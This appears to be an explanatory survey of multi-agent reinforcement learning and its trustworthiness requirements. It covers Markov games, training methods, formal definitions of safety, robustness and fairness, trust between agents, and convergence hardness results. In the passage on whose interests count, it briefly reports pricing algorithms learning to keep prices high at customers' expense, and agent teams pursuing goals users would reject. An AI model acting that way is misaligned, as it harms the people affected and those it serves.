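# Trustworthiness in multi-agent reinforcement learning

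## How do several agents learn together by reinforcement?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes at least part of the environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that grades the result. Training adjusts the agents so that they collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the approach for warehouse robots, board and video games, driving, electronic trading and traffic signals. The field takes its learning rules from single-agent reinforcement learning, and it uses game theory to describe situations in which one party's result depends on what the others do. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods and applications, Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) expect trustworthiness to become a major research topic, since users must be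 able to rely on how the agents interact as well as on each agent alone.

### One set of traffic lights

For example, *Digital Twins for Intelligent Intersections* (2025), a review of traffic-control research, describes the usual setup for traffic lights at a single junction. The agent observes queue lengths, waiting times and the current signal phase (the set of movements that have a green light together), changes the signal, and earns more reward when vehicles lose less time.

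The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states, where a state is a full description of the junction at one moment, and A is the set of actions, here the phases the agent can choose. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the present state is assumed to contain everything relevant to what happens next. For example, given the length of a queue, how the queue built up makes no difference.

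A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by increasing powers of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is minus the number of waiting cars, and the light leaves 10, then 6, then 3 cars waiting. With γ = 0.9, the return is −10 − (0.9 × 6) − (0.81 × 3) = −17.83. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's main textbook, gives two equivalent readings of the discount factor: γ is the weight on later rewards, or 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends after any given step. Under both readings, γ is part of the goal's definition, so changing it changes the problem the agent has to solve.

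Since traffic is partly random, the agent can only aim at the return it would earn on average. The value function V(s) is that average for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy, and it obeys a recursion that underlies much of the field:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. A closely related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The agent normally starts without knowing p or R, so it has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, does so with a small correction after every step:

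Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and the new one based on the latest step, where the maximum is taken over the next actions a′. α sets how much of this gap the update closes. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random because an untried phase might be better.

### From one light to a network

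When there is a second light a block downstream, the outcome depends on what both lights do. Cars released by the first light pass through if the second is green, but pile up between the two if it is red. Methods for whole networks therefore try to coordinate neighbouring junctions, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes. They aim for patterns such as the green wave, in which a column of cars meets one green light after another.

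The model for this case is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is a tuple

⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Rᵢ}, p, γ⟩

where N is the number of agents, S is again the set of states, and each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and its own reward function Rᵢ. At every step all agents choose at once, and their choices together form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). The departure from the Markov decision process lies in what the other two functions take as input. The next state comes from p(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), and agent i's reward is Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′), so both depend on what everyone did. With N = 1 the stochastic game reduces to the Markov decision process.

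A single agent's policy therefore has a value only in combination with the policies of the other agents. The set of all the agents' policies is the joint policy. While the other agents are still learning, their policies change, so each agent faces a changing environment.

In a stochastic game every agent observes the whole state. Real junctions have detectors on nearby roads and little else. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace such limits to two origins: physical facts, such as the range of a radio link, and restrictions that designers impose to keep a problem manageable. For a team under these conditions the usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives a definition that, in the notation used above, comes to

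⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, R, p, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

A single reward function R has replaced the separate ones, so every agent receives the same number at every step. Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. H, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode. (If agents have partial views but separate rewards, the model is a partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the shared-reward case.)

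No agent observes the state, so each policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) chooses agent i's action based on the history hᵢ of what that agent has observed and done so far. For example, a record that the upstream light turned green half a minute ago is evidence of approaching cars that the local detectors cannot yet register. Some researchers use policies that react only to the latest observation, but Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

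In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), for example, one agent controls each of nine junctions in a 3 × 3 grid. Each agent observes 79 numbers, of which 64 describe nearby traffic and 15 describe the signals at its own junction and the four around it. It then chooses among eight signal phases. Each junction's local reward depends on the vehicles on its incoming roads, and the agents are trained on a team reward, which is the sum of all nine local rewards. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) uses 25 junctions, with five phases at each and a decision every five seconds. Its traffic simulator enforces the signals' timing and safety rules, which are not part of the learning.

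### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

The reward functions determine what kind of problem the agents face. In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a fully competitive one, such as chess, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. All other settings are mixed, meaning the agents' interests sometimes align and sometimes conflict. A road network can be cooperative or mixed, depending on the rewards the designer chooses. It is cooperative if all nine lights receive the summed reward, but mixed if each light is rewarded only for its own queue, because a light could then gain by sending cars onto a road that is already congested at a neighbouring light.

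When agents share a reward, as a team does, the goal is the joint policy with the highest expected return. When their rewards differ, a joint policy that is best for one agent may be bad for another, so researchers borrow other standards from game theory. The most common is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can be worse for every agent than another joint policy, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, two agents each cooperate or defect. Both receive −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect; if only one defects, it receives 0 and the other −5. Each agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would be better off cooperating. A game can also have several equilibria. If two agents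 receive 10 for choosing the same one of two options and nothing otherwise, "both choose A" and "both choose B" are equally good equilibria.

Regret, by contrast, measures in hindsight how much less an agent earned over a run of play than the best fixed policy would have earned against the moves that the others actually made. Albrecht and colleagues work through ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first agent collects a total of −21. Defecting every time against the same opposing moves would have brought −15, so its regret is 6, or 0.6 per round. An agent has "no regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The calculation holds the other agent's moves fixed, though an adaptive opponent might well have responded differently to constant defection.

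### Ways to train the agents

*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) sorts training methods by whether an agent needs information from the others while its policy is being improved, and whether it needs outside information when it acts. Under full central control, it needs both. In the version that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, one controller keeps every agent's history and picks every agent's action. This turns the team into one large agent, but it requires constant communication and a choice among all joint actions. The nine-junction grid already has 8⁹ joint actions, about 134 million.

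Independent learning is the other extreme. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method, such as the Q-learning rule above, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It trains only on its own observations, actions and rewards, and acts on its own observations at execution. Junctions never have to exchange information, so the method also suits cases where there is no simulator and the agents must learn while deployed.

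Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between these, and Amato calls it the most common approach. The agents share information while they learn, typically in a simulator, and afterwards act on their own observations. Amato knows of no formal definition, and he counts any method that uses information or coordination during learning that will be unavailable at execution. Most of the methods that follow are of this kind.

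**Centralised critics.** Many single-agent methods train two neural networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. After each step, training compares r + γV(s′) with the critic's earlier estimate, V(s), and makes the chosen action more likely if the new value is higher. Since the critic is not needed after training, it can use information that the actor will never have, such as the queues at all nine junctions. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent a critic that also takes the other agents' actions as input. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) combines a critic that estimates the value of the overall situation with an update rule that limits how far a policy can shift at once. Both methods train with information from the whole team, but at execution each agent uses only its actor and its own observations.

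**Value decomposition.** These methods apply to teams with one shared reward. They split the value of a joint action into one utility function per agent, in such a way that if every agent picks the action with its own highest utility, the combination is also the best joint action. Value decomposition networks, or VDN, do it by addition:

Q(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

Suppose an upstream light's utilities are 3 for north–south and 1 for east–west, and the downstream light's are 2 and 4. The highest possible sum is 7, and the lights reach it without communicating when each chooses the action with its own highest utility. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which can combine the utilities nonlinearly and weight them according to the state. The network must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's utility never lowers the total. During training, VDN uses the shared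 reward and all agents' histories and actions, and QMIX also uses the state. During execution, each agent uses only its own utility function and history.

The restriction rules out the payoffs of some simple games, such as the one in which two agents earn 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. A sum of separate utilities would give the two matching outcomes the same total as the two mismatched ones, but here the totals are 20 and 0. A monotonic mixture also fails, because each agent's better option depends on what the other chooses.

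In **parameter sharing**, agents with the same role use a single neural network. The nine-junction study treats its junctions as interchangeable and updates one common policy for all of them. Training pools every agent's experience. At execution, each agent runs its own copy of the network on its own observations, so agents can still act differently at the same moment. Designers often combine parameter sharing with one of the methods above.

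Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two meanings of **self-play**. In the looser one, all agents use the same learning algorithm. In the stricter one, mostly found in competitive games, a policy trains against itself, learning to exploit its own weaknesses and then to remove them. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, was an early example of the stricter kind, which requires symmetrical roles because one policy must play every side. Training improves that policy with experience from all sides, but at execution it plays a single side using that side's observations. Population-based training expands the opponents to a collection of policies, including earlier versions of the learner.

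## What must be true of a team of learned agents before it is called trustworthy?

Zhou, Liu and Tang name three needs that multi-agent reinforcement learning has yet to meet. Methods must keep working as the number of agents grows (scalability) and while the other agents change their policies (non-stationarity), and people must be able to trust the trained system. They divide trustworthiness into safety, robustness, generalisation and ethical constraints (privacy, fairness and transparency). They define safety and robustness mathematically and generalisation in words, while each ethical constraint has its own partial measures.

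### Safety as a limit on cost

A designer who wants drones to avoid collisions can subtract points from the reward for each one. The drawback is that a large enough gain elsewhere then pays for a collision. The definition that Zhou and colleagues adopt keeps two separate accounts, one for reward and one for harm. The model is a constrained stochastic game:

⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, R, {Cᵢⱼ}, {cᵢⱼ}, p, γ⟩

N, S, Aᵢ, p and γ mean what they did in the stochastic game, and R is a single reward function for the whole team. Cᵢⱼ is the j-th cost function of agent i. Like the reward, it turns a state, a joint action and the next state into a number. The limit cᵢⱼ is the most of that cost the agent may run up, and mᵢ is the number of cost functions agent i has. The team looks for the joint policy π that maximises

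J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to

Jᵢⱼ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢⱼ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ cᵢⱼ, for every agent i and every j from 1 to mᵢ.

sₜ and aₜ are the state and the joint action at step t, Σₜ sums over all steps, and E_π is the average over many runs under π. J is the expected return, and Jᵢⱼ is calculated the same way, with a cost in place of the reward.

Every cost depends on the joint action, so one agent can push another over its limit, as when a drone flies into one that is hovering. Certifying one agent's safety therefore requires specifying how the others behave.

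The limit also applies to an average. Suppose each collision adds 1 to the cost, the limit is 0.05 per flight, and we ignore discounting. A team that has one collision in every twenty flights meets the limit. So does a team that flies 199 times without a collision and then has ten on the next flight. The definition treats these two records as equally safe, though an operator might not. It also covers only harms that someone has written a cost function for. The report later discusses whether training methods can guarantee that a team stays within its limits.

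### Robustness as the best worst case

The account by Zhou and colleagues builds on a survey of single-agent learning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the aim of robust training as

max_π min_{U ∈ F} J(π, U)

U is whatever the designer is unsure of: the state the agent observes, the action it actually carries out, the reward function or the transition function. F is the set of values U might take, and J is again the expected return. The formula scores each policy by its lowest expected return over all U in F, then selects the policy with the highest score. If one policy earns 100 normally and 20 at worst, and another earns 80 normally and 60 at worst, ordinary training selects the first and robust training selects the second.

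Zhou and colleagues give two versions for several agents. The first concerns false observations. Up to M of the N agents are under attack, and Bⱼ is the set of false states that an attacker can show to agent j. A perturbation ν picks one false state for each attacked agent. The value of state s to agent i is then

V̂ᵢ(s) = max_{πᵢ} min_ν Σₐ π(a | s, ν(s)) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γV̂ᵢ(s′) ]

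The bracket contains the next reward plus the discounted future value, and the two sums average this over joint actions a and next states s′. The attacked agents choose their actions based on ν(s), while the environment responds according to the true state s.

In the second version the agents see correctly, but the designer has an inexact model of the world:

V̂ᵢ(s) = max_{πᵢ} min_{R̂ᵢ, p̂} Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_{s′} p̂(s′ | s, a) [ R̂ᵢ(s, a, s′) + γV̂ᵢ(s′) ]

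The minimum now runs over all the reward functions R̂ᵢ and transition functions p̂ that the designer considers possible.

In both formulas, agent i maximises only over its own policy, although the joint policy π also includes the other agents' policies. When the agents have different rewards, the formulas therefore need an equilibrium concept. For uncertain rewards and transitions, researchers have defined a robust Nash equilibrium and a form of Q-learning that converges to it. For false observations, Zhou and colleagues report that the traditional solution concepts do not always exist, so researchers proposed a new one.

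Calling a team "robust" means little without stating the set of disturbances it should withstand. Leaving out disturbances that occur in real use gives false confidence, but making the set too broad produces an overly cautious policy, because training prepares for conditions that will never occur. Xu and colleagues describe a compromise called distributional robustness, which assumes that the possible conditions follow some probability distribution and guards against the worst distribution in a set. It tends to produce less conservative policies. None of these formulas measures resilience, which is how well the team recovers after a disturbance ends.

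### Generalisation and the ethical constraints

Zhou and colleagues define generalisation as the ability of agents to carry what they learned in one setting into new ones without much modification or retraining. Agents that control traffic signals, for example, should work in other cities and at other times of day. Xu and colleagues make the definition more precise with two questions about any test. The first is whether the test settings come from the same distribution as the training settings, a different one, or one that keeps changing. The second is whether the settings differ in the starting state, the dynamics, the reward, or only how the scene looks to the agent. A claim that a policy "generalises" is hard to interpret without both answers.

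Privacy has the most exact measure among the ethical constraints. An algorithm satisfies differential privacy if altering one individual's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε = 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 11%, so someone who sees the output learns very little about the individual. Most of the work that Zhou and colleagues review concerns single agents. For teams, they describe one method for planning under differential privacy and another designed to work with encrypted data, and they briefly mention three more studies.

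Fairness changes its meaning on the way from the definition to the measurements. Zhou and colleagues define it as the absence of discrimination against groups of people by race, gender, age and the like. Research on learned teams mostly asks something else, namely how evenly the agents share the reward. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, measure this with Jain's fairness index:

JFI = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / ( N × (x₁² + … + x_N²) )

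where xᵢ is agent i's total reward over one episode. The index is 1 if all totals are equal and 1/N if one agent has everything. An episode counts as a fairness failure when the index is at or below a threshold the tester sets. Their running example has three predators chasing one prey, each losing points at every step according to its distance from the prey. If two keep up and one lags far behind, the totals might be −10, −10 and −40 (the numbers are only for illustration). The index is then 3,600 / 5,400, or 0.67.

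The index is convenient but has some odd properties. Adding 50 points to each predator's total raises it to 0.82, although no predator has behaved differently. Wang and Xie describe a predator that falls behind, rejoins late and contributes little to the capture, but whose total stays close enough to the others' for the index to look normal. In a Dec-POMDP, the index is always 1 because the agents share a single reward, so measuring fairness this way requires the designer to record separate rewards.

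A high team return does not guarantee that the agents share it evenly. Wang and Xie searched for unfair episodes in trained teams by evolving variants of episodes already seen, in three simulated environments and with two training methods, QMIX and independent Q-learning. With the same budget as its competitors, their search found on average 221% more failures than the strongest of them. Because the search targeted bad cases, this result is better evidence of the search's effectiveness than of how often unfairness occurs. Few earlier methods had tested learned teams for fairness, and in 2023 Zhou and colleagues listed three multi-agent methods designed to train for it.

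Transparency has no comparable score. Zhou and colleagues distinguish explainability, where the system gives a reason that people can follow, from interpretability, where people can understand its inner workings. Several of the seven works they cite on these topics replace or approximate the neural networks with decision trees, which a person can read as a series of if–then choices.

Others compute Shapley values, which divide credit using a method from game theory. If robots A and B earn 10 together, but A alone would earn 4 and B alone 2, then A adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 6, and B's is 4. With many agents there are too many combinations to try, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample. An engineer can use the values to see how much each robot contributed. As Zhou and colleagues note, these values don't show precisely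 why a robot took a particular action, which an accident investigator would want to know.

### What a team adds

Xu and colleagues had already covered three of the four parts: robustness, safety and generalisability. They called these intrinsic because they took human preferences and the design of the agent and environment as given. They left privacy, trust, ethics and fairness to future work. Zhou and colleagues added most of these as a fourth part and extended the whole account from one agent to many.

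Examining each agent's policy alone is not enough to establish that a team is trustworthy, because policies that look sound individually may still combine badly. One agent's wrong decision can make the whole team fail, and attackers can also target the messages between agents. Teams also raise the issue of fairness among agents, which does not arise for a single agent. Because the joint policy becomes more complex with every added agent, each of these properties is harder to check in larger teams.

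People complicate matters again, and Zhou and colleagues set out four challenges that arise when learned agents work among them:

- People intervene, which changes the environment from the agents' point of view, and their needs change too, so the reward function may have to change with them.
- Human behaviour varies with geography, culture and belief, and machines in turn influence it. Existing models of human behaviour mostly leave that influence out.
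- The systems are mixed. People have different roles, the hardware carries different sensors, the software combines several algorithms, and decisions may come at different intervals.
- Research on scale counts machines, while a real system may include many people as well.

Each of these weakens an assumption behind the formal definitions above. The constrained game, for instance, has a fixed number of agents and fixed cost functions, so it poorly describes a delivery system where human workers come and go and managers revise the rules every few months.

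### Do the rival lists disagree?

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use "scalability", "robustness" and "generalisation" inconsistently, and that each term leaves something out. Researchers studying scalability typically consider the number of agents but not whether behaviour stays stable when the agents' relationships change. Those studying robustness often add noise but keep the team and its goals the same. Hu and colleagues propose assessing adaptability instead, along three dimensions.

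Learning adaptability is whether the training method remains stable with more or fewer agents, works for cooperative, competitive and mixed goals, and can run on distributed machines that are not synchronized. Value decomposition, for example, needs significant changes when each agent has its own reward. Policy adaptability is whether the trained policy can handle new tasks, new objectives or unfamiliar partners. Scenario-driven adaptability is whether the test environments are varied enough to represent real use.

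Separating the method, the policy and the test is useful because evidence about one is often used to support claims about another. But only policy adaptability describes a team that someone might deploy. A flexible training method can still produce a brittle policy, and a varied benchmark is a property of the test rather than the team. The framework also has no equivalent of a cost limit or a privacy requirement, so a team could adapt perfectly to every new situation and still do harm in each of them.

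*Trustworthiness in multi-agent UAV systems* (Le, Minghim and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on drone teams, has a longer list than the four-part account: safety, robustness, privacy, accountability, explainability and fairness. Le and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues for their definition of trustworthiness, and their summary of the literature puts the last four items under "ethical constraints". Their real addition is accountability, by which they mean monitoring decisions so that they do not harm users or society, and finding the root cause when damage occurs. The list is not very firm, since their conclusion gives the review's focus as reliability, security, sustainability, explainability and fairness.

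| Requirement | Xu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | main part | main part | main part | outside the framework |
| Robustness | main part | main part | main part | within adaptability |
| Generalisation | main part | main part | future challenge | within adaptability |
| Privacy, fairness | future work | ethical constraints | ethical constraints | outside the framework |
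| Transparency or explainability | not listed | ethical constraint | ethical constraint | outside the framework |
| Accountability | not listed | not listed | ethical constraint | outside the framework |
| Scalability | not listed | separate need | future challenge | within adaptability |

These lists mostly cover the same properties but group them differently, and the groupings can be arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues put the gap between simulation and reality under generalisation, while Le and colleagues put it under robustness. The survey by Zhou and colleagues also lists coping with other agents' unexpected behaviour under robustness in one place and under generalisation in another. Xu and colleagues had already acknowledged that the categories overlap, since a policy that tolerates noisy observations also generalises to states near those it trained on.

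Two papers can both report a "robust" team when one varied the sensor noise and the other replaced a teammate. Both uses of the word are correct, but robustness to one change does not establish robustness to the other. It is safer to check what changed, by how much, and what the tester measured than to rely on the label.

The one substantive difference is scope. Adaptability concerns whether the team keeps performing, while the lists by Zhou and colleagues and by Le and colleagues also include what the team does to people, and no level of performance makes up for failing one of those requirements. The requirements may also conflict. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a safety limit can make an agent too cautious to explore rewarding options, and that training for robustness can smooth a policy so much that it does its ordinary task less well. The size of any such trade-off will vary by application.

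Outside multi-agent reinforcement learning, the word "trustworthy" covers further requirements. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025) adds truthfulness for language-model agents. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, uses the word for language models that follow human preferences and disclose only appropriate information. These requirements might not apply to a drone team, even one that satisfied every definition above.

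### Trust between agents

Some research with "trust" in the title is about a different relation, whether one agent relies on another. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, where agents on a square grid must agree on a value. Each reliable agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and the correct value is 1. In every round, an agent sends its value to its neighbours, then picks its next value at random from its own and those it received. Faulty agents always send 0. Each reliable agent keeps a yes-or-no trust score for every neighbour and ignores those it distrusts. It learns when to flip a score by independent Q-learning, with a reward of +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value and −1 otherwise.

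With this mechanism, significantly more of the reliable agents held the correct value than when all agents trusted each other. But agents often judged their neighbours inaccurately. They distrusted many reliable ones, often without being distrusted in return, and tended to stick to their own values. The set-up partly explains this. An agent's policy takes only its current trust scores as input, so it cannot react to what a neighbour has just sent. Also, as the reward is written, an agent next to a faulty one can never earn +1, because the faulty agent always holds 0.

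Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures an agent's trust in its teammates by how often it pays to check their work. The agents are language models rather than jointly trained policies. Three copies of a model and one scripted partner must assemble a four-part password, and each knows only its own part. Checking another agent's part costs a coin. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, but if nobody volunteers, the game removes one agent at random. Chen compares each model's checking rate with that of a memoryless copy of the same model, so that a naturally cautious model does not count as distrustful.

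When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less often. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. In the games with a failing partner, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. The samples are small, with only five runs per model for the reliable partner, and the penalty for indecision is specific to this game.

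The experiment cleanly separates trust from trustworthiness because Chen fixed the partner's reliability in advance. One model trusted the same flawless partner a great deal, while another trusted it hardly at all. The spacing of errors also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's part of the password after the partner made two consecutive errors, compared with 24% after two errors spread further apart.

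Trust among the agents is weak evidence about whether a person should trust the team. Well-placed trust between agents saves effort and can isolate a faulty member, but agents can also rely on each other completely while pursuing a goal their users would reject.

### Trustworthy to whom?

The operator's interests are the easiest to write down, because the operator usually chooses the reward, the costs and the limits. For example, a warehouse owner wants the orders filled and the robots undamaged, and a constrained game can express both. Partners, meaning other companies' machines or the people working alongside the team, also need to predict what the team will do, although they did not train with it. A joint policy can be excellent for its operator and still depend on conventions that no newcomer knows.

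Outsiders are the least protected, since neither the reward nor the costs include them unless someone adds them. Zhou and colleagues define safety in terms of harm to the task or to other agents, and they say that use in human society would need added constraints to protect people. Le and colleagues ask for accountability that extends to society, but they describe it in words and attach no limit to it.

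Whether a team counts as fair depends on whose outcomes are measured. Suppose nine traffic lights each receive the same total reward, so that Jain's fairness index is 1. Drivers on one minor road may still wait through many cycles, because the index compares only the agents, which are the lights. If an engineer computed the index over drivers' waiting times instead, the same trained lights might score poorly. The problem is sharper with pricing algorithms, which may learn to keep prices high and so serve the sellers who run them very well at the expense of customers, who have no part in the training.

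## Why do guarantees fail when the other agents are learning too?

Q-learning provably converges to the best policy when a single agent learns in a fixed environment, provided the agent keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof does not apply when other agents are also learning, because their changing behavior keeps changing the agent's environment.

### The environment one agent faces

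In a stochastic game, the next state depends on everyone's actions through p(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), but agent i controls only aᵢ. Its own chance of reaching s′ is an average of p over everything the others might do, with each combination of their actions weighted by its probability. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, this gives

pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ_{a₋ᵢ} p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π_{j≠i} πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

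where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i, and the product is the probability that they choose those actions in state s. (If the agents have partial views, each πⱼ takes agent j's observation instead of s.) This is agent i's effective transition function. The same averaging turns Rᵢ into an effective reward function. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call the result the induced Markov decision process. If the others kept their policies fixed, agent i could solve it with single-agent methods.

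The true function p stays the same, but the formula for pᵢ includes the other agents' policies, so an update to any of them usually changes pᵢ. Suppose cars released by an upstream light clear the next block with probability 0.9 if the downstream light is green and 0.2 if it is red. If the downstream light is green 30% of the time in this state, the cars clear with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If an update to the downstream light's policy raises that 30% to 80%, the probability rises to 0.76.

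A game with a single state shows the effect on rewards. Two agents each choose A or B. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If the partner plays A with probability q, choosing A yields an average of 10q and choosing B yields an average of 5(1 − q).

| Partner's probability of A | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | B |
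| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | A |

The better choice switches at q = 1/3. The rules of the game are the same in both rows, but the agent's best policy is reversed. The agent's return can also change even if its policy doesn't, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agent that always plays A earns 2 on average in the first row and 6 in the second.

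### The broken premise and stale experience

The guarantees assume stationarity, meaning that the transition and reward functions stay the same over time, and this assumption fails when the other agents are learning too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the usual conditions on the step size α. The steps must add up to infinity, so that learning can overcome any bad start, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the estimates settle.

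Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. In a one-step game, they also make each estimate the plain average of every reward the agent has received for that action, which works well only if the partner's behavior stays fixed. Suppose the agent has tried A and B 1,000 times each against a partner with q = 0.2, so its estimates are 2 and 4, and the partner then moves to q = 0.6. If the agent keeps trying both actions equally often, it needs about 500 more tries of each before the estimate for A overtakes the one for B. A constant step size would let the estimates adjust faster, but they would keep fluctuating.

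Many deep-learning methods also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each stored step records what followed an action under the partners' old policies. If 80% of the buffer dates from q = 0.2 and 20% from q = 0.6, with both actions equally represented, the samples resemble play with a partner who chooses A 28% of the time. The average payoff in these samples is 2.8 for A and 3.6 for B. Training therefore favours B, although A is worth three times as much as B against the current partner.

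### Cycling in matching pennies

Learning can fail to settle even when every agent has perfect information about how to improve. In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 from the second if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, the first player's expected reward is 4xy and the second's is −4xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

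Suppose both players repeatedly adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own reward, at the same moment and with a step size of 0.05. The first player's reward rises with x at rate 4y, and the second's rises with y at rate −4x, so one step gives

x ← x + 0.2y and y ← y − 0.2x

The squares of the new values add up to 1.04(x² + y²), so the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by √1.04 at every step, an increase of about 2%. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, the players spiral outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 32 steps, and by step 86 one of them shows the same face every time. With smaller steps, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

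If each player adds to its gradient the change in that gradient since the previous step, the distance eventually shrinks by about 2% a step instead of growing, even with the same step size of 0.05. Researchers call such rules optimistic, and some of the convergence results below depend on them.

### What the theory rules out

Most of the theory concerns games with few enough states to list, where every agent observes the state. The usual goal is "no regret", or sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The theory also distinguishes Markov policies, which depend only on the present state, from policies that use the episode's history.

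Even an opponent that never changes its policy can be hard to learn against. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) considered one fixed, unknown opponent. If its policy is Markov, finding the best response is as easy as ordinary single-agent learning. If its policy may depend on the history, they showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an approximate best response, assuming that none can solve learning parity with noise. That problem is to identify a hidden subset of bits from examples labelled, sometimes wrongly, by whether the subset's sum is odd. An opponent can pose the same problem by tying its moves to the parity of certain earlier moves. This is hard even with two states and two actions per player, because the difficulty comes from the length of the episode. From the same construction, Bai and colleagues concluded that sublinear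 regret is computationally hard to achieve against an opponent that uses a Markov policy within each episode but may switch policies between episodes.

The learner may also lack information, which more computing power would not fix. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, studied a learner that sees its opponent's actions but not its policies. They proved that, for any learning algorithm, regret after K episodes of H steps can be at least proportional to the smaller of K and 2^H. With 30-step episodes, 2^H is more than a billion, so in practice regret could keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. The result holds even in a small game where the opponent uses one fixed history-dependent policy and the learner is compared only with the best Markov policy.

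If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret against the best Markov policy can fall to the order of √K. The learner can also compete with history-dependent policies only if the opponent chooses from a small set of policies; otherwise the exponential bound returns. Revealing policies does not remove the computational problem. Liu and colleagues proved that it persists even when the learner knows the game and the opponent picks from a known, small set of Markov policies.

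These opponents may behave in any way at all. Agents that run the same learning algorithm might do better, and in games with a single state they do, because efficient algorithms give every player sublinear regret. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proved that this result does not extend to Markov games, even with two players. When the players choose Markov policies independently of each other, no polynomial-time algorithm can give both of them sublinear regret in every such game, assuming that PPAD ≠ P. This assumption means that some problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, have no polynomial-time solution.

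Foster and colleagues proved a corresponding result for players who may use history, but it requires three players and the slightly stronger assumption that even fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in PPAD. Both theorems apply even to a central algorithm that is given the whole game and controls all the players. For unknown games, Foster and colleagues proved without any such assumption that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players.

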